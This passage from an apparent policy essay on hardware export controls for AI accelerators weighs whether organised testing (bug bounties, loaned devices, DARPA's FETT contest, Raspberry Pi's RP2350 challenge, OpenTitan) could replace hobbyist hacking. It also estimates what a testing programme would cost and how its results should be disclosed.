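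If Rohlf is right, China's state laboratories will find the flaws with or without hobbyists, who could not help them much or stop them. One could conclude that the absence of hobbyists matters little, but Rohlf doesn't draw that conclusion. He says the design must be nearly perfect to have lasting value, which sounds more like a reason to test it further.

The conclusion also treats a state and its companies as one attacker. An agency that finds a flaw might use it for years without telling any cloud company, since each new user makes exposure more likely. Public discovery would then change who can use the flaw, and Nvidia and the US government would learn something that only their rival had known. In software, about half of the flaws a laboratory keeps secret seem to come out within five years under heavy public scrutiny. If the same would be true of chips, the absence of scrutiny lets the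 laboratory keep more of them secret.

States can lose control of their secrets too. The Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's hacking tools to the public, and the WannaCry worm spread using one of the flaws those tools exploited. A government that counts on a rival's laboratory to keep quiet about a flaw is relying on that laboratory's security as well as its discretion.

Aarne and Petrie expect that, under an international agreement, each country's intelligence agencies would look for cheating by the others and report it, much as they do with nuclear technology. But an agency might be less willing to report a flaw in the mechanism itself if it hoped to use that flaw.

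### Is the absence only a delay?

A fourth argument, which also lacks a well-known defender, is that hobbyists will eventually work on these chips. Old accelerators become cheap, perhaps a decade or so after launch, and a licence or location check would give their new owners a restriction to remove. Hobbyists will then find the H100's flaws, and makers will learn from them as console makers did.

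The V100 example suggests that this will happen only to chips with a lock their owners dislike, and even then the findings would come late. If hobbyists started on the H100 around 2031, a control on it would already have been in use for most of the chip's working life. Their findings would help with newer products only if Nvidia had kept the same parts in them.

A lock that holds for ten years may be all a government needs, because by then the chip is too old to train a frontier model. That supports the view that the absence of hobbyists protects the controls. But private attackers won't wait for prices to fall, so the chip isn't necessarily safe during the ten years before hobbyists arrive.

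### The facts that would decide it

This disagreement depends largely on how much public and secret discoveries overlap. Low overlap can mean that flaws are plentiful, so two searchers rarely find the same one, or that each flaw is very hard to find. Ablon and Bogart couldn't tell which was true of their data. If a chip has many flaws, publishing one gives smugglers an attack and leaves a state laboratory with many others. If it has only two or three, finding one in time to fix it in the next production run makes the chip meaningfully more secure. A small, carefully written Boot ROM should be closer to having only a few. Nobody has published the overlap for chips, though an agency could estimate it by counting how many of the chip flaws it once kept secret have since become public.

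The effect of publishing a flaw also depends on whether owners will receive the fix. In the worst case, publication lets the holder of every unfixed smuggled chip use the flaw. Publication then reduces exposure only if the share of chips left unfixed is smaller than the share whose holders could already use the flaw in secret. If a fifth of the chips are already exposed, more than 80% must get the fix.

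For a flaw in silicon, *f* is zero on the chips already sold, so publication can't reduce their exposure. It can still lead to better new chips, and it gives governments a reason to stop relying on the old ones. For a flaw in firmware, *f* depends on whether the control can force an update. Petrie and colleagues propose that the security processor should stop the accelerator unless it gets regular updates, for example every three months. That would bring *f* close to one for many firmware flaws. It wouldn't work against a flaw that lets the owner switch off the requirement, and Rohlf warns that updates are difficult to enforce on a device in an adversary's hands.

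Forced updates also create a political problem, because whoever signs them could add new restrictions. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve each update and letting owners return to a basic set of rules that everyone had accepted in advance. An owner who did so might be able to refuse security fixes along with the new rules, unless the basic version also received the fixes.

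The last factor is how long the control has to hold. Assuming RAND's average life of 6.9 years and a constant risk of disclosure, a flaw known to one private group has about a 75% chance of staying out of public view for two years, but only about 31% for eight. A location check meant to slow smuggling during a chip's first two years could therefore benefit somewhat from silence. A control that must last as long as cloud companies keep their chips needs a plan for when its flaws become public. Aarne and Petrie make a similar distinction for treaties. They would accept an improvised mechanism at first, but they expect governments to worry more about possible attacks over time and eventually demand a design that all of them have examined.

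## Can organised programmes do the work of a hobbyist community?

A chipmaker or government can get outsiders to test a chip without waiting for hobbyists to take an interest. It can pay for reports of flaws, lend out hardware, run a contest, sell a cheap chip for people to attack, or publish the design. Companies and public agencies have tried all five on phones, ordinary processors and small security chips, and each has exposed real flaws. The most successful was a contest on a chip that costs about a dollar. Within about a year, it did most of what a hobbyist community does. The bounties that accelerator makers offer would help a government much less, because they generally exclude physical attacks by a chip's owner.

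### What the bounties cover

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a new security flaw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) quoted Nvidia as saying that it had no such programme, but Nvidia now has a public one. In late November 2026 it listed two software products: the Container Toolkit, in which Wiz had found a serious flaw, and the CUDA Toolkit, for writing programs that run on GPUs. Rewards run from $150 to $15,000, and the list includes no accelerator, boot code or GPU firmware.

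Nvidia also excludes attacks that need physical access to a victim's machine. For the Container Toolkit, it rejects reports of attacks that require the attacker to already control the software that runs the containers. But somebody trying to get around a location check or a licence has that control from the start.

AMD and Intel pay more, and their programmes do cover some hardware and firmware:

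| Maker | Highest reward | Data-center accelerators | Physical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $15,000 | Not listed | Excluded |
| AMD | $30,000 for hardware, $15,000 for firmware | Instinct is not on the paid list | Excluded if the attacker has to open the case |
| Intel | $100,000 for hardware, $30,000 for firmware | Gaudi, its accelerator, is not named, but server products are eligible in general | Excluded if the attacker has to open the case |
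| Apple | $2 million, before bonuses | None for sale | Up to $500,000 for an attack on a locked device |

The AMD and Intel terms are from April 2026. Intel pays nothing for attacks in its "Owner-Attacker & Physical Access Attacks" category. It generally pays for attacks by a malicious operating system, which an owner could install, so its bounty covers part of what a government would want to know. Apple's $500,000 reward is for an attack more like a thief's than an owner's.

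Outside researchers do find flaws where bounties pay for them. ITPro's *Intel expands its bug bounty program with Project Circuit Breaker* reports that 97 of the 113 flaws outsiders found in Intel's products in 2021 were reported through its bounty program. Apple has paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each.

A maker may also fix a flaw even if it wouldn't pay a reward for finding it. In December 2025 AMD released protections against a physical attack on its server processors, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the processors' security feature wasn't designed to stop that attack. Researchers still have to fund this kind of work some other way. AMD and Intel both expect them to get their own hardware, and Nvidia's top reward would cover about half the price of an H100.

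Bounties mostly fail to supply open knowledge. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all forbid participants to discuss a flaw without written permission. Under the April terms, AMD applied this rule even to reports it judged ineligible for payment. Someone who reported a flaw in an Instinct accelerator through the programme could therefore have gone unpaid and still needed AMD's permission to discuss it.

SC Media's *AMD faces backlash over denied bug bounty and changed disclosure rules* describes a similar complaint from a researcher who reported a serious flaw in AMD's update software. AMD reportedly refused a $10,000 reward after a 124-day embargo because the type of attack was out of scope, and later changed its disclosure rules. Hobbyists can learn little from other people's work in a programme like this until the company chooses to publish it.

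### Lending the hardware

Apple lends a special iPhone, the Security Research Device, to selected researchers with a record of finding security flaws. They can switch off protections that an ordinary owner can't, and run their own code at the deepest levels of the system without first having to break in. The loan lasts 12 months and can be renewed. The phone must stay on the participant's premises, and participants must promptly report any flaw they find with it.

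By the time Apple invited applications for 2024, participants had found 130 serious flaws. Apple had rewarded more than 100 of their reports, with a median payment of almost $18,000. It also lends phones to some university teachers, which helps train newcomers, something bounty programmes mostly don't do.

An equivalent for accelerators would remove the biggest cost for an outsider, as the Voting Village's organisers did by buying used voting machines. It could also give researchers legitimate access to hardware like the A100 engineering sample that Krohn's group compared with the mining card. Intel has done something similar on a small scale with ordinary processors. According to I-Connect007, it gave 20 researchers computers with Core i7 chips for the first event of Project Circuit Breaker, an expansion of its bug bounty programme.

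However, the loan doesn't show how long the phone's normal lock would last. A researcher who starts inside the system can find flaws there quickly, but hasn't measured how hard it is to get in. MacRumors' *Apple Launches Security Research Device Program* (2020) reported that when the scheme opened for applications, its rules barred participants from discussing a flaw with others before a publication date. Because Apple lends only a limited number of phones, most people can't check a finding on one.

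### Thirteen thousand hours on ten flaws

From July to October 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest that recorded how much work the attackers did. In the contest, called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), DARPA let members of Synack, a company that organises freelance security researchers, try to break processors it had been funding. The processors were designed to block common kinds of software attack on hardware.

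DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers found 10 valid flaws, seven of them critical, in over 13,000 hours of work. That is about 1,300 hours per flaw. DARPA gives no total cost, but at an assumed $100 an hour, the researchers' time would have been worth about $1.3 million. The design teams fixed four of the flaws during the contest, and the researchers confirmed that the fixes worked.

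This result is much more useful than Nvidia's bulletin of 114 fixes because it includes the hours, so readers can see how hard people looked. However, the average researcher spent only about 22 hours, which is enough to notice a mistake but probably not to develop a difficult attack on unfamiliar hardware. By comparison, breaking the Switch's security processor took at least 300 hours.

Most of the reports came from an open challenge to write any program that would disprove the designers' security claims, rather than from the flawed programs that DARPA supplied as targets. Hobbyists work in a similar way, since they choose how to attack a system. The result is a good argument against giving testers too narrow a task.

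The researchers worked over the internet on programmable chips in Amazon's cloud that behaved like the new processors. This made the contest easy to run for hundreds of people, but it tested only what a renter could do. Without physical access to the chips, nobody could try fault injection. DARPA (2021) later released the testing platform as open source, so it stayed available after the contest.

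### A one-dollar chip

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, came closer to recreating the conditions that produced console hacking. In August 2024 it launched the RP2350, a simple $1.10 processor for electronic devices. The chip has secure boot, fuses that can hold secrets, and circuits meant to detect fault injection.

The company offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from the fuses within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Four entries then succeeded, and Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* says it paid all four in full, for a total of $80,000. All of them required physical access to the chip:

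- Aedan Cullen used a power disturbance to make the chip misread its own security settings.
- Marius Muench used fault injection to make the Boot ROM run unsigned code.
- Kévin Courdesses used a laser to defeat the signature check.
- IOActive, the company that had studied satellite terminals, largely read the fuses' contents with equipment that chip factories use to investigate faults.

Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired separately, found a fifth weakness with electromagnetic pulses.

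The entries led Raspberry Pi to revise some of its beliefs as well as fix its chip. It concluded that it had overestimated how well its detectors worked, how hard it is to inject several faults reliably, and how much a laser attack costs. A company that tested only against its own assumptions could easily have missed all three mistakes.

The findings also became public. The contest rules gave Raspberry Pi the right to publish the entries and use them to improve its products. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), later written by the winners and Hextree's Thomas Roth, describes all five attacks and possible defences. Cullen and Courdesses entered without an employer's backing. Ten chips cost $11, so people repeating the cheaper attacks can afford to destroy some.

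About a year after launch, the company released a new version of the chip with a revised Boot ROM. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* reports that this version fixed four of the five weaknesses. The remaining weakness, IOActive's, takes expensive equipment and a lot of patience to exploit. Chips already sold keep the older flaws. By then the company had sold over half a million small computer boards built around the RP2350, so it is fortunate that the contest began at launch.

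A second contest has been less conclusive. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 to anyone who could recover an encryption key by measuring the chip's power use. Almost six months later nobody had won. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* explains that the company then switched off one of the defences to make the attack easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026.

This was a clever change, because an attack that works only on the weakened version would show how much the remaining defences contribute. But nobody had won by then, which could mean that the code was strong or that too few skilled people had tried. One reader commented that the prize was far too low to attract them. Raspberry Pi would know more if it asked entrants, including unsuccessful ones, how many hours they had spent.

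The first contest exposed flaws, tested the maker's claims, gave a rough idea of how long the lock would last, and left published work for newcomers to learn from. But it couldn't reproduce a lasting motive. Few people need to unlock an RP2350, so interest depends on curiosity and on Raspberry Pi continuing to offer prizes.

### Publishing the design

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, a security chip whose design anyone can read, test or manufacture. Google developed it with several partners over about seven years, and the non-profit company lowRISC maintains it. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) says the chip is now in Chromebooks and that Google expected to use it in its data centers later in 2026. More than 275 people have contributed code.

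Outsiders can see the mistakes made in designing OpenTitan as well as the finished design. In *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (Ah-kiow and Tan, 2024), two university researchers examined 170 bugs that OpenTitan's developers had found and fixed. They judged that 90 of these, or 53%, could have affected security. The developers took an average of 21 days to resolve those 90 and 36 days to resolve the others.

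A figure like 90 is more reassuring than no figure, even though most makers would rather not publish one, because it shows that people were looking for bugs and acted on what they found. Security bugs stayed at about half of the total throughout the project's first years. That gives a rough sense of what a serious review of a security chip should find, though the other bugs in a commercial accelerator might be quite different.

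The project turned to Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute with a certified hardware laboratory, to test how the finished silicon behaves under physical attack, which reading the design doesn't reveal. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes tests with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and precise power measurements, on the assumption that a very capable attacker has the chip in hand. The work led to several improvements, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*.

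The institute worked closely with OpenTitan's designers, so its evaluation was less independent than a hostile attack would be. But the project publishes its test tools, which lets other laboratories repeat the measurements. Of the five programmes, this one best addresses a rival government's suspicions, because that government could run the tests itself.

Making a design open doesn't mean anyone is paid to attack it. OpenTitan's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* promises public credit to people who report flaws but doesn't mention money.

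### A cheap stand-in for the accelerator's security block

The RP2350 and OpenTitan suggest a way for people to test an accelerator's security functions without buying an accelerator. The maker could put those functions in a separate block with an open design, and also sell that block as a chip costing a few dollars. Hobbyists, students and contest entrants could attack the chip, and the maker could fix the flaws they found before building the block into a $30,000 product.

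*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) provides most of what an organised programme would need. A maker could publish the design of the paper's flexHEG security processor for outside audit even if the rest of the accelerator stayed secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives another reason to separate the security processor from the rest of the accelerator. When one chip both runs a workload and checks it, improving security may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which the maker has strong commercial reasons to avoid.

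Google says developers are already adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra, a root of trust that chipmakers can build into large data-center chips. A flaw found in a Chromebook's OpenTitan security chip might therefore also matter in a server. The Switch and the mining card happened to reveal flaws that also mattered for Nvidia's expensive chips, but in both cases those chips were already on sale when the flaws became public.

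If a maker planned for it, a contest could be over before the accelerator's design was final. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding such hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and the RP2350 went from launch to corrected silicon in about one year.

But a stand-in can't reveal flaws in how the security block connects to the rest of the accelerator. In FETT, most of the critical flaws came from interactions between the hardware, its firmware and the operating system. Somebody who had only the security block couldn't see a similar mistake in an accelerator.

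An attacker might also leave the block alone and get the accelerator to run without it. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier if the maker added the block to an existing product as a separate component. Building it into the main chip would make it harder to bypass, but would also make the connection harder for outsiders to examine.

Physical attacks don't transfer reliably from one chip to another. A disturbance that causes an error in a small, simple chip may do nothing to a large one with a different power supply and manufacturing process, and the reverse is also possible. A cheap stand-in works well for testing the Boot ROM's logic, but showing that a finished accelerator resists fault injection would still require testing real accelerators and ruining some of them.

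### What would fifty accelerators cost?

A programme that bought 50 H100s at $30,000 each, in line with the August 2026 estimates, would spend $1.5 million on chips. The newer B300 would cost roughly $80,000 per GPU at US server prices. The other costs below are assumptions for a two-year programme with ten staff, at $300,000 per person per year. The programme would also offer four prizes of $500,000 each, the amount Apple offers for a physical attack on a locked device.

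| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 accelerators | $1.5 million | $4 million |
| Staff | $6 million | $6 million |
| Servers and laboratory equipment | $1 million | $1 million |
| Prizes | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Total** | **$10.5 million** | **$13 million** |
| Cluster of 100,000 | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| Programme as a share of the cluster | 0.35% | 0.16% |

The cluster is about the size that O'Gara and colleagues give for training one frontier model, and its value here includes only the chips. Even if the staff cost three times as much, the H100 programme would cost less than 1% of that value. Petrie and Aarne suggest that AI developers would start to see a control as a significant burden if it raised their costs by 1 or 2%. One percent of the H100 cluster's value is $30 million, almost three times the whole testing budget.

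The 50 chips account for only about 14% of the H100 budget. A price that keeps out almost every hobbyist therefore makes little difference to an organised programme, which has to spend most of its money on people. Ten full-time staff would work roughly 40,000 hours over two years, about three times as many as all the researchers in FETT combined.

Fifty chips is also a reasonable number for finding weaknesses that vary from chip to chip, such as the memory errors that the Toronto team looked for. If a fraction *v* of all chips has a weakness, and the tests always detect it when it is there, the chance that testing *n* randomly chosen chips misses it is (1 − *v*)^*n*. If one chip in ten has the weakness, testing a single chip would miss it 90% of the time, and testing 50 would miss it only about 0.5% of the time. But a mistake in the Boot ROM is in every chip of the same version, so the extra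 chips matter mainly because the staff can destroy some without running out.

### When should the results come out?

OpenTitan asks people to wait before publishing a flaw until a fix is in place and users have had time to install it. This is a good rule for firmware, but applied strictly, it would keep an unfixable flaw in silicon secret indefinitely. Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, told a reader that the best balance between secrecy and openness may change as more vulnerable devices come into use. His company could publish early because its chip was new, but the maker of an accelerator with a million units in use would have more to lose.

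If testers break a control that governments already rely on, it would probably make sense to publish the result before the method. The testers could promptly announce which chips are affected, what the flaw allows, how many hours it took to find and whether new chips will have a fix. They could withhold the working attack for a fixed period, such as two years, rather than let the chip maker choose the date. Officials would then know to stop trusting the control, while smugglers would still have to work out the attack themselves.

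If testers announce a result but withhold the method, outsiders can't confirm it. A second team could repeat the test confidentially, but that would reassure the testers' own government more than a rival one. Other attackers would also learn from the announcement that there was something to find.

Export controls also complicate staffing. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A team with access to Nvidia's confidential designs might therefore need licences for some members or have to work without those people. The rules generally don't restrict technology that is already public, which is another advantage of an open security block.

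A maker also can't always decide who hears about a flaw. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required lowRISC to warn European authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in OpenTitan. If a similar duty applied to an accelerator, its maker would have to tell European officials about a flaw it knew smugglers were exploiting, even if the US government preferred otherwise.

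### Who should pay?

Nvidia could run the testing most easily, since it has the chips, the designs and staff who already do this work. But it would be paying people to find reasons to distrust its own product, and under its present bounty terms it would also decide what they could say. Nvidia would probably help most by supplying the hardware and documentation while somebody else chose the testers and set the publication date.

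The government that requires a control has the clearest reason to pay, because its policy fails if the control does. DARPA's contest is a precedent for spending public money on attacking a chip. On the design side, ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned Petrie and Aarne's reports, which include a detailed list of the attacks a control should withstand. O'Gara and colleagues suggest regular audits against standards modelled on FIPS, the US government's rules for equipment such as encryption devices. Audits would catch known weaknesses but wouldn't replace people who are free to try attacks the standard doesn't mention.

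A charge of about $10 on each of a million accelerators could also cover the cost of the $10.5 million programme. If the control were part of an agreement between rivals, each side would probably want to pay its own team, and both teams would need access to the same chips.
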